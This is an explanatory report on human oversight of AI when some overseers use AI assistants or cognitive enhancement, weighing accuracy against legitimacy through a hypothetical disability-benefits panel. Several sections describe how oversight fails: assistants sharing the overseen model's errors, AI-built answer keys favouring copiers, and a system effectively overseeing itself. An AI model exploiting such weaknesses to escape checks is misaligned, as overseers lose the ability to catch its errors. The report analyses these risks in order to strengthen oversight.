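# Whose judgment counts in overseeing AI when some people are cognitively enhanced and others are not

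## What human oversight of AI is and what counts as augmentation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor, check and, where needed, overrule or stop an AI system. A radiologist who rereads a scan after a program has marked it clear is overseeing AI, as is an official who reviews an automated refusal of a benefit before the letter goes out. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, on the reasoning that people may catch failures that technical safeguards miss. An overseer is a person with the task and authority to check an AI system's outputs or conduct.

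Some people who oversee AI now check it with the help of another AI system, and some may one day take drugs or carry implants that improve their thinking, while others refuse such aids. If the two groups disagree about an output, an organisation needs a way to decide whose judgment counts. The answer depends on what oversight is for and how these aids affect their users' judgment.

### What an overseer does

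*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers discussed what human oversight involves. The paper treats oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. An organisation has to give someone the job and train them for it, so a bystander who happens to spot an error does not count.

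Human oversight of AI has two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means watching what the system does and comparing it with a standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means correcting an output, halting the process, escalating the case or sending the system back for retraining. Between the two, the overseer has to judge how serious a risk is and whether it warrants action. For example, a radiologist using a program that looks for fresh bleeding in head scans might see that it has missed a bleed, judge that the patient is in danger, override the output and rewrite the report.

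Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of patterns. For example, a safety officer who watches the figures over weeks and sees an AI program repeat the same kind of miss may restrict it to certain patients. They also add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. Disagreements between overseers are easiest to see in real time, where two people can look at one output and reach opposite conclusions.

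In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whose approval nothing happens, from a person who acts as a switch and can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They count the second role as oversight. Someone who watches closely and seldom steps in may therefore oversee very well. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but never thinks about any of them is not overseeing the process, even though each decision requires the clerk's approval.

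### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that their actions change the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which a person loses through exhaustion or through a job so dull that the mind wanders. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

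Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into questions an employer could ask about a particular job. Together, the two accounts amount to five practical requirements.

| Requirement | What the overseer must have | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Timely signs of trouble, such as logs, confidence estimates and comparisons with outside benchmarks | The signs lie scattered across several systems or arrive after the harm |
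| Understanding | Enough knowledge of the task and of the AI's weak points to read those signs correctly | Earlier beliefs, or the AI's own output, steer the reading |
| Time | Long enough to think and then to act | The chance to override lasts a few seconds |
| Authority | A real power to correct, halt or escalate | The stop button does nothing, or nobody heeds the objection |
| Willingness to object | A wish to reduce risk that survives the cost of speaking up | Targets reward quick approval, or every override means another report to file |

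The last two rows are easy to neglect because an organisation can meet them on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles of good design that overriding the system should not harm anyone's career, and warns that people who must approve every case end up rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Authority also seems to affect how well people think they understand their task. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

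Better tools help mainly with the first two rows. An AI assistant can gather evidence, explain a technical point, and may save time, but it doesn't give anyone the authority or courage to object. It can also harm the understanding it is supposed to improve. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computed risk score along with the defendant's file. A high score draws the judge's attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. They suggest that overseers might form their own view before looking at the AI's output.

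### Two families of augmentation

In this report, augmentation means any technology that improves a person's cognitive performance, whether it works inside or outside the body. There are two main kinds.

Biomedical enhancement covers drugs, brain stimulation, implants and genetic change in healthy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition, which counts an intervention as enhancement when it improves a person beyond what health requires. Whether something is an enhancement therefore depends on its use. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. A drug for attention can likewise be either.

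AI assistance is augmentation by an external AI system that supplies evidence, explanations, judgments or recommendations. Overseers are assisted if they judge with such a system and unassisted otherwise. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, belong partly to both families of augmentation, since many rely on AI to interpret the signals they record.

Today, AI assistance is the augmentation that some overseers have and others lack. It needs no surgery or prescription, and a person can start and stop using it within hours. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, cite automated financial advisers and systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis as existing examples. Biomedical augmentation is much less developed. Erler and Müller describe brain-computer interfaces as mainly therapeutic, and those that both read and stimulate the brain as still in development.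 Implanted electrodes carry risks of infection and brain damage that few healthy people would accept to do office work better. One company's headband for measuring attention reached some Chinese schools, but researchers have questioned how reliable such devices are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of the writing on enhancement leans towards thought experiments set in the future, and the use of drugs and implants in oversight is still largely hypothetical.

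### Whether using AI enhances a person

Some philosophers deny that using AI makes a person more capable. A calculator gives the right answer without improving its user's arithmetic, and Erler and Müller suspect that near-term uses of AI will be similar. They propose "intellectual augmentation" as a broader category that includes both true enhancements and mere tools.

Nyholm, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (2024), illustrates this doubt with the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. An employee of DeepMind, the company that made AlphaGo, placed the stones where the program indicated. Nyholm supposes that this man hardly knew the game, and then imagines him receiving the moves through a hidden earpiece, so that Lee believes the man himself is the stronger player. The case raises the question of whether the man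 has been enhanced.

Nyholm offers two tests for enhancement. Under the first, a technology enhances us if it lets us act in good ways or with good effects, so the man counts as enhanced. Under the second, he must deserve credit for the moves, and he does not because he has shown neither talent nor effort. Nyholm prefers the second test and uses the term "quasi-enhancements" for such cases, in which the person behaves as if he were more intelligent.

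AI could still truly enhance people if it became part of their minds. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook or computer can become part of someone's mind if it is constantly at hand, easy to consult, and trusted enough that its owner automatically accepts what it contains. Nyholm allows that AI could qualify, provided the user can also take credit for the result. But he reports that Chalmers thinks a system like ChatGPT may operate too independently of its user, and that the philosopher Karina Vold thinks a tool extends the mind less the more autonomously it works. Clark is more hopeful, and argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature.

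Nyholm's second test is relevant to choosing overseers because it picks out how much of the judgment is the overseer's own. A hospital that wants bleeds found should care about that, even if it does not care who deserves the praise. The condition of automatic trust matters most here. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI fails this condition because it is too capable for automatic endorsement, and that users have to adjust their trust case by case. An overseer who fully met the condition, accepting the assistant's view as readily as a memory, would have an extended mind but would be useless as a check on that assistant.

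### What makes a check independent

An independent check is a review whose errors are not caused by, or shared with, the system under review. Baum and Laux test for independence by asking whether the reviewer could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by other means. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram flagged by an AI and weighs it against the patient's history could have done so, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay could not. Independence in this sense is a matter of degree, and people can fall short of it even when they are not consulting a system at the time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has come, over years, from a warning system's predictions. Even when she overrides the system, she thinks partly in its terms. They call her position precarious because overseeing a system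 requires being able to assess it at least partly from outside.

Independence is also institutional. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI companies that evaluate their own products to firms that audit their own accounts. Outsiders have little reason to trust even careful evaluations unless the evaluator is visibly separate from the company being evaluated.

Both concerns arise when an overseer's assistant and the system under review have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company did so somewhat more often. Models used as graders scored weaker models too highly,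 especially those from their own company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Using an assistant from a different company does not solve this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three leading models from three companies made many of the same mistakes, although each was right more than 90% of the time. Together, they supplied about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies tested models without human overseers, who may notice mistakes that their assistants miss. The results therefore show a risk that assisted overseers will inherit these errors, but only experiments with people can measure how much they do.

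### Accuracy, error-catching and the right to decide

People who argue about augmented overseers often conflate three questions that can have different answers: who judges most accurately, who catches the AI's errors, and who has the right to decide.

A hypothetical example illustrates the first gap. Suppose a system recommends granting or refusing applications and is right in 95 of 100 cases. An overseer who approves every recommendation is also right in 95 cases but catches none of the five errors. A second overseer, who judges the applications on her own, agrees with 82 of the system's correct recommendations and catches three of its errors, so she is right in 85 cases. She catches more errors than the first overseer even though she is less accurate overall.

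She raises 16 objections, three correct and 13 mistaken, and her value depends on how they are handled. If every objection overturned the system's answer, the number of correct results would fall from 95 to 85. If every objection led to a careful review that always found the right answer, the number would rise to 98. An organisation that picks overseers by their accuracy alone would reject her in either case.

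The right to decide depends on legitimacy. An authority or procedure is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept its decisions beyond those decisions being correct. A clerk does not gain the right to rule on appeals by predicting their outcomes better than the judge. Evidence about accuracy can help determine who should have authority, but it cannot settle the question alone. Gaube and colleagues list the legitimacy of oversight among the problems their framework leaves open.

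### Five overseers who disagree

A public agency might have a panel of five people oversee an AI system that recommends whether to grant or refuse applications for disability support. Each recommendation takes effect unless the panel stops it. All five members have the same training, the same authority and the complete file. Three of them use an AI assistant that summarises the file, assesses the recommendation and answers questions about it. The assistant runs on the same underlying model as the system under review. The other two members decline all augmentation and read the file themselves.

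The system recommends refusing an application. The three assisted overseers find the refusal sound, but the two unassisted overseers believe it rests on a misreading of a medical report and want to stop it. Nobody has decided in advance how many overseers must object to stop a refusal.

The three may be right, and their assistant may have helped them see something in the file that the other two overlooked. Or the assistant may have repeated the system's misreading to each of them, in which case their three votes are little more evidence than one. Nobody in the room can tell which happened. The applicant could accept that the majority is usually right and still ask why people who consulted the same model that refused her should make the final decision.

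How much can be learned from the split depends on the details of the case. If the three had taken a memory-enhancing drug instead, their agreement would be easier to trust, because a drug has no connection with the system's mistakes. An assistant from another company would have a weaker connection with those mistakes, but still some. If the assisted three had objected while the unassisted two saw nothing wrong, the shared model would make the objection more credible, because the three would have found a fault that their own assistant was prone to miss.

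## The case for letting the most capable overseers decide

The agency whose panel split over a refusal of disability support could settle such disputes by deferring to the overseers who are usually right. If its three assisted overseers judge these files better than the two who decline assistance, the assisted overseers' view should prevail, even when absences leave them in the minority. People who defend this rule base it on the applicant's interests and do not see it as a privilege for the augmented. The applicant needs a correct decision and gains nothing from a fair distribution of influence among officials.

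In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue that a biomedical enhancement that made people better at citizenship would also benefit those who never used it, whereas critics often assume that the benefits of enhancement go to the enhanced person, usually at a rival's expense. Jefferson and colleagues compare enhancement with education, which helps people compete for jobs but also gives everyone else better-informed fellow citizens. They also address the worry that a politically skilled elite might use its skill for its own benefit.

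### From knowing better to holding authority

Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and the name for arrangements in this spirit, which give more power to people judged to know more, is epistocracy. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), set out the reasoning behind it as three theses, in order to attack it:

1. Claims about what a political community ought to do are, at least often, true or false.
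2. Relatively few people know these truths, and they know them significantly better than others do.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold political power.

In oversight, the first thesis is often easy to accept, because there is a fact about whether the refusal rests on a misread medical report. It is harder to accept when a panel must also settle questions of value, such as how many mistaken grants to tolerate to avoid one mistaken refusal. The second thesis depends on whether augmentation makes people more accurate, which is an empirical question. A later restatement of the theses on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians includes reliability as well as knowledge. This suits AI assistance well, since an overseer with a good assistant may get more files right than her colleague without knowing more medicine.

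The case depends mostly on the third thesis, and Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* supplies the reasoning behind it. If good outcomes are what make a decision procedure legitimate, and some people reach good outcomes more often, then the procedure is more likely to be legitimate when those people control it. They need not form a permanent elite. Drawing on Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Danaher notes that a group may have better access to the right answer only for a narrow set of decisions, or only for a time. That makes the view more attractive for oversight than for government. An agency could give assisted overseers the final say on long medical files, give it to unassisted ones on interviews, and revise the division every year as the tools change.

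Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know better which are which, but he denies that knowing better gives them authority over others. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what I should eat and still have no right to make me eat it. Estlund also thinks that authority must be acceptable to the reasonable people who live under it, a requirement that defenders of an equal say rely on.

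The fallacy is easier to avoid when staffing an agency than when deciding who should rule a state. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, separates the claim that people must obey an expert because she is an expert from the claim that expertise is the proper basis for filling positions of authority. On the second claim, the authority comes from the position. If an agency appoints the weaker of two candidates by mistake, only the weaker one has the power to stop a refusal. Viehoff doubts that experts have a right to such positions, but he sees nothing wrong with considering expertise when designing institutions or choosing who will serve in them. The case for the most capable overseers is therefore most plausible as a rule for making appointments. The agency tells applicants that it has tried to put its best judges in the job, and any duty applicants have to accept the result rests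 on the law that set up the agency.

### Incompetence as a disqualification

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the political philosopher Jason Brennan argues for restricting the vote without relying on Estlund's third thesis. He replaces it with what he calls the anti-authority tenet, the principle that ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics justifies keeping a person from power over others. This doesn't imply that knowledge entitles anyone to rule.

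Brennan imagines three juries: one ignores the trial and convicts anyway, one convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that a defendant who knew this would have no duty to accept the verdict, and that a government that knew this would be unjust to enforce it. He draws his competence principle from such cases. It holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made by anyone in an incompetent or unreasonable way. He extends the principle from juries to police, judges, officials and finally voters, because their decisions also have serious consequences and the people affected cannot opt out.

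Decisions about disability support fit this description. An applicant cannot take her claim to a rival agency, and if it is denied she may be unable to pay her rent. If someone on the panel cannot follow a medical report, she has grounds for complaint against the agency whether or not that person's vote changed the result.

It is less clear that the principle favours assisted overseers. Brennan judges each decision by how people reached it, not by their average record, and he holds that a jury which reasons well in every other trial still wrongs the one defendant whose case it botches. An overseer who approves whatever the system recommends resembles the jury that ignored the trial, even if she is right 95 times in 100. A colleague who reads each file carefully and is right 85 times may satisfy the principle better.

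Still, relying on someone else need not be careless. Brennan describes a voter, Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister endorses some of them. He allows that Sally might be a competent voter if she has good evidence of her sister's credentials. By contrast, he argues, a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witchdoctor's alphabet soup spells out wrongs the patient, even if the drug is the right one. An assisted overseer's competence therefore depends largely on her grounds for trusting the assistant. She is in Sally's position if she knows how it has performed on similar files, but closer to the doctor's if she trusts it because the agency bought it.

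### A fixed bar and a rising one

Any rule that excludes incompetent people needs a threshold of competence, and cognitive enhancement raises the question of whether that threshold can rise. The philosopher Daniel Wikler considered this question in a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. The cognitively normal majority restricts the civil liberties of people it judges incompetent, for their own good, for example by letting a guardian control their money. Suppose most people enhanced themselves until an ordinary adult of today seemed to them as badly equipped for life as people judged incompetent seem to us. Wikler argued that, by the same reasoning, the enhanced majority could restrict the liberties of the unenhanced minority for the minority's own good.

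Competence can mean having enough ability to manage one's own affairs, in which case other people's gains make no difference. It can also mean being able to handle the tasks one's society sets. Those tasks get harder as the majority becomes more able, so a person could become incompetent without changing at all.

In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) describes how the second process might occur without anyone doing wrong. Most people think adults have the right to set up democratic institutions that children may not join and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have a similar right to introduce arrangements too complex for the rest of us. Douglas treats this as a kind of harm in itself, since it would make harming the unenhanced permissible in more circumstances.

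An office could raise its standard in the same way without any surgery. Suppose the agency gives most of its overseers an assistant and, because they can now handle more work, increases the daily load from 20 files to 60. An overseer who was competent last year but still works unaided starts to miss things. Her errors would be real, but they would reflect a workload that her managers chose, and they might cite those errors as the reason for moving her.

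The liberal reply to Wikler is that the threshold for competence should stay where it is, even if some people are enhanced. Classical liberalism permits competent people to restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but it doesn't permit enhanced people to do the same to the cognitively normal. An adult who can understand her options and roughly foresee their consequences is competent to run her own life. Someone else's ability to run it better doesn't entitle him to do so, just as a financial adviser's skill doesn't entitle him to control his brother's wages.

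Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, reaches a compatible conclusion about people who refuse enhancement. He imagines a liberal state where genetic enhancements are safe, effective and available to all, but many people decline them because they distrust the government and the companies involved. He considers this irrational, but argues that a state which treated their refusal as a sign of incompetence would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon be coercing people.

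*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2016) contrasts the standard view, which assesses a person's abilities without reference to the decision she faces, with the usual practice, which requires more competence when the risk is greater. An agency overseeing AI could reasonably follow that practice and ask more of someone who can halt a power station than of someone who reviews parking fines. But the requirement would rise with the danger of the task, not with the abilities of one's colleagues, so an unassisted overseer who was competent enough for a given risk last year would still be competent enough.

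The liberal reply to Wikler's argument can protect an unenhanced citizen from guardianship without giving her a claim to a seat on the panel. Both the argument and the reply concern people's freedom to run their own lives, while an overseer has power over other people's. Brennan holds that people have basic rights to decide for themselves but no basic right to decide for others. A pilot who fails an eye test loses her licence to fly passengers, but nobody thinks she has lost a civil liberty.

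### When a role carries a duty to enhance

If applicants may demand competent overseers, they might also demand that overseers use whatever would make them competent. *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* (Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent, 2014) defends a similar duty for surgeons and pilots. The paper considers drugs such as modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, and methylphenidate, which treats attention disorders.

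Professional duties already grow with technology. When surgeons first washed their hands in carbolic acid to kill germs, few had access to it and nobody had established its benefits or risks. Once it was cheap, safe and known to work, surgeons could no longer refuse to use antiseptics. Societies also expect some people to take drugs that affect the brain for the sake of others. People with epilepsy must control it if they want to drive, and the legal justification is the danger to other road users. Safety concerns may not rule out this expectation in every case, since doctors have prescribed methylphenidate to children for more than two decades.

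In 2009 Queensland Health, an Australian health authority, came close to this reasoning when it suggested that tired surgeons could take up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, the equivalent of five or six cups of coffee. It preferred caffeine to modafinil because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get. Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that neither reason would rule out recommending modafinil in a later report.

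The duty they defend would arise only if the drug were effective and relatively safe, and perhaps only in emergencies, when a tired surgeon could neither nap nor hand over to a rested colleague. In 2014 nobody had established that such drugs reduce fatal mistakes by surgeons or pilots. The lawyers Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen had found that the law of England and Wales imposed no such duty on surgeons, largely because of doubts about the drugs' efficacy and side effects. Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber also ask, in *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, whether professionals who enhance themselves take on further responsibilities. Researchers on a University of Oxford project framed the legal question as whether enhancement raises the standard of care. If it does, enhanced overseers could face blame for errors that nobody would hold against an unenhanced colleague.

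The argument is in one respect stronger for AI assistance than for modafinil. An AI assistant is software that an overseer who dislikes it can close, not a drug, so the comparison with carbolic acid fits it better. The argument then depends mostly on whether the assistance works. If it reliably prevented wrongful refusals, an overseer who left it off out of habit would owe applicants an explanation.

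The duty to enhance has a limit that matters more for oversight than for surgery. *Who Should Enhance?* (Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent, 2014) argues that enhancement is wrong in some activities, including some educational ones, partly because it would undermine their purpose. A surgeon's patient wants the tumour removed and cares little how the surgeon stayed awake. An overseer, however, is there partly to provide judgment that doesn't repeat the system's mistakes. An assistant built on the same model as the system could lead the overseer to repeat those mistakes, even while raising the overseer's average performance. A duty to use it would then be hard to defend.

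### Whether the better judge's verdict replaces one's own reasons

Suppose the agency has established that one judge is more reliable than the others. The others have still formed their own views of the file, and it is not obvious what they should do with those views.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a legitimate authority provides a service. People do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow its directives than if they weigh those reasons themselves. A directive replaces their own assessment as a basis for action, because weighing the two together would let the less reliable judgment back in. Viehoff considers this the best available argument for obeying experts, although he doubts that it succeeds in politics. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends the idea from action to belief. If I have good grounds to think that someone is more likely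 than I am to be right about a question, her belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces my own reasons on the question.

In the example of the 100 applications, the overseer who disagreed with the system 16 times got 85 right. She could have got 95 right, as the system did, by always accepting its answer.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, rejects the idea that an expert's judgment should replace our own reasons. She argues that we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word as evidence along with everything else we know. Someone who has set their own reasons aside cannot notice when an expert says something absurd or monstrous. The danger is greatest when people have learned to trust an expert who has gone wrong.

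Lackey could still be right despite this arithmetic, because an overseer can overrule the system in some disagreements and defer in others. Suppose she is very sure of herself in only three of her 16 disagreements, and is right in two of those. If she overrules the system only in those three, she corrects two errors and introduces one, for a total of 96. Overruling selectively is better than always deferring whenever a person can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely than not to be right. Defenders of replacement doubt that people can do this reliably, since everyone sometimes feels sure and is wrong. Whether they can is a factual question, and the answer may differ between spotting a misdated letter and making a subtle diagnosis.

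Raz's version leaves more room for oversight than Zagzebski's because the overseer defers only in what she does. She can let the system's answer stand, form her own opinion and send the file for review. If she deferred in what she believes, as in Zagzebski's version, she would have no dissenting opinion to record.

### Who certifies the capable

Deference also requires knowing whom to defer to. On Viehoff's account, an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, but only if they can identify the expert reliably enough. They gain nothing if finding the expert is as hard as solving the problem. Estlund asked in 1993, "Who will know the knowers?", and answered that no knower is knowable enough for all reasonable citizens to accept.

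Competence is easier to test in oversight than in politics, because some oversight tasks have answers that an examiner can check. An agency could slip old files with known outcomes into each overseer's caseload and count the mistakes. Where the outcome is unknown, or the task is too hard for human examiners, the agency might ask an AI system to prepare the answer key. If that system is the same model as the overseers' assistant, the test would favour whoever follows the assistant. For example, if the key is wrong about five files in 100, an overseer who copies the assistant would score 100, while one who gets every file right would score 95. Going by these scores, the agency would promote the overseer who copied. When Kim and colleagues used real models as graders, the models showed this sort of bias by marking mistakes they shared as correct.

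Brennan expects parties to use a voter exam to exclude their opponents' supporters, and interest groups to fight for control of the agency that runs it. He admits that a badly run exam could produce worse results than universal suffrage, and he suggests trying it in a single American state first. For AI overseers, the obvious interested party is the company that sells the assistant, which would profit from a test that its customers pass.

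Brennan also replies that societies already tolerate rough tests of competence. Voting ages exclude some able 17-year-olds and admit some incompetent adults, and he thinks a decent exam would be about as unjust as that. Part of his defence is that almost anyone willing to make the effort could pass. That holds for a fixed standard, but if the standard follows the performance of people with the latest assistant, an overseer could study hard and still fail. She could then qualify only by accepting the assistance she had declined.

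Perhaps the people subject to the decisions could certify the overseers. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already tends to produce rule by the more competent while avoiding the usual objections to epistocracy. By analogy, an elected council could appoint the agency's overseers and answer to the voters for its choices. The council would still need data on how well the candidates perform, and whoever compiled the data would have much of the influence over those choices.

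### When the most accurate judge is the AI

The third thesis does not restrict authority to humans. Danaher makes this point by replacing Estlund's knowers with algorithms. If people may claim power because they reach the right outcomes more often, then a system that reaches them even more often has a better claim. He calls the result algocracy, in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them.

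Suppose the agency's system is more accurate than its best human reviewer. If accuracy alone confers authority, the system's verdict should prevail over the reviewer's whenever they differ, including when the question is whether the system has made a mistake. The system would in effect oversee itself and approve its own errors.

A defender of the most capable could accept this conclusion for some tasks. Where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, paying people to make a system's results worse is hard to justify. The conclusion is harder to accept for decisions about disability support, where a wrongful refusal may harm the applicant long before an appeal succeeds. Brennan's version avoids the conclusion as long as the standard of competence stays fixed, because a reviewer who meets it still does when a better one appears, but no human overseer would meet a standard raised to the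 level of the AI.

Danaher himself argues that a procedure's legitimacy depends only partly on its outcomes. If only outcomes mattered, an inquiry could justify treating witnesses cruelly if that produced more accurate findings. He also values people's ability to participate and to understand what is being done to them, and he fears that opaque systems sacrifice both, even with a human nominally in charge. Someone who agrees with him can still prefer capable overseers, but must sometimes choose between greater accuracy and an explanation the person affected can follow.

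The view also changes if capability means something other than accuracy. An agency could rank overseers by how many of the system's errors they catch and how many false alarms they raise. The system would then rank last as its own overseer, since it catches none of its own errors. Assisted overseers would rank high if their assistants helped them find errors they would have missed alone, and low if the assistants led them to drop correct objections. The two members who read the file unaided might then be the most capable people on the panel.

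## The case for giving augmented and unaugmented people an equal say

Defenders of an equal say can accept that augmented overseers judge better and still deny, as Estlund does, that expertise alone confers authority. An equal say can mean that each citizen has the same power over the laws and standards an AI system must follow, or that each overseer's objection carries the same weight on a panel. Philosophers have written mostly about citizens, and their arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to a panel of officials.

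### Power that people can accept

A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, however skilled the surgeon is. Estlund points out that most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. He rejects expertise as that basis, using religion as an example. If one religion were true, along with everything it implies about politics, and knowing best gave people authority, its followers could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted them. Estlund thinks the doubters' error would not entitle anyone to coerce them on grounds they reject.

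He therefore requires that political power have a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. If everyone had to accept it, a racist who wants to dominate others could veto any law that stopped him. Crazy or vicious views are disqualified, but many mistaken views still count. An atheist's objection to a law based on Catholic doctrine, for example, counts even if the doctrine is true.

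An applicant for disability support might doubt that overseers become more reliable by using an assistant built on the same model as the system they oversee. That doubt is neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's account the agency cannot justify extra votes for assisted overseers just by asserting that they know better. It might be able to justify them with evidence the applicant could check, such as published error rates on old files with known outcomes.

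Estlund does not think equality is enough to make a procedure legitimate. If it were, the agency could legitimately decide each claim by flipping a coin, since everyone would have equal influence if nobody had any. He concludes that a legitimate procedure must also tend to reach good decisions. In his view, democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view, although a procedure that isn't acceptable to all of them might be more accurate. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial binds people even when the verdict is wrong, so a jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent may not release him.

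The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a far better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The charge of circularity has some force, because whoever decides which views are qualified largely decides which arrangements meet the requirement. Some philosophers also found the case for the requirement weak. Estlund's *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) notes that David Copp had called one of its key features a stipulation, and that Gerald Gaus had described the argument for it as "very modest".

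The case for an equal say doesn't depend entirely on this requirement. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) bases the authority of democratic law on equality itself, arguing that someone who disobeys a law that everyone had an equal say in making fails to respect the others as equals. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* gives the more practical reason that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. That reason applies better to a dispute about how generous disability support should be than to one about the contents of a medical report.

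### How much better an unequal system would have to be

Even a strong claim to equal power might be outweighed if an unequal system did far better. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) considers this possibility by supposing that people have a right against "asymmetrical subjection", which means that nobody may have legal power over another person that the other lacks over them. People in a democracy still have power over each other. For example, a majority can impose a speed limit on drivers who voted against it, but each of those drivers has the same power over any member of the majority as that member has over the driver.

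Estlund compares the right to equal power with the right against paternalism, which has a known limit. A parent may stop a small child from running into the road because the child falls below some threshold of competence and stepping in prevents a serious mistake. Preventing a serious mistake is not enough alone, a point also found in the liberal reply to Wikler. Estlund asks whether the right to equal power has a similar limit. The exclusion of children from voting suggests that it does, so defenders of democracy have to explain why the threshold should not be much higher. Their task is harder because a vote, unlike a choice about one's own life, is partly a way of ruling others.

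He gives no figure for how large the improvement must be. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 9,000 right when every overseer's objection counts equally. If giving extra weight to assisted overseers' objections raised that to 9,050, 50 more people a year would get the right decision. If objections still counted equally, those people could fairly ask why they should lose money for the sake of equality among officials.

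The right against asymmetrical subjection does little to support equal votes among the officials. A vote on a claim gives an official power over the applicant, not over the other officials, so unequal votes on the panel do not subject one official to another. Equal votes also wouldn't put the applicant on equal terms with the panel, because she has no vote on the officials' own claims. The applicant and the officials are equals as voters who elect the legislature that sets the panel's powers. Estlund's argument therefore protects an unaugmented citizen's vote in elections much better than it protects an unaugmented official's vote on a claim.

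Estlund also asks why, if many qualified views are mistaken, his own requirement to satisfy them should matter so much that a society gives up more just decisions. He thinks a defender of democracy could answer that the value of equality outweighs the loss, that democratic decisions are good enough to make the loss small, or both. He doubts that the first answer works without the second, so even on his view the case for an equal say depends partly on how well ordinary people decide.

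### Taking part and understanding

Danaher's fear that opaque systems shut people out also bears on an equal say. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

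Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each incoming item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers can understand that this saves space and fills orders faster, but they cannot find an item without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that as officials adopt one useful system after another, public decisions could become just as dependent on algorithms.

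Danaher thinks that a general explanation falls short of treating an applicant as a moral equal. It would let her know that the system picks out claims that probably fail the rules, much as the warehouse workers know what the shelving is for. She doesn't need to understand every line of code, but she must be able to examine and dispute the factors that counted against her. He doubts that designers can easily make this possible, because companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each algorithm works in combination with many others.

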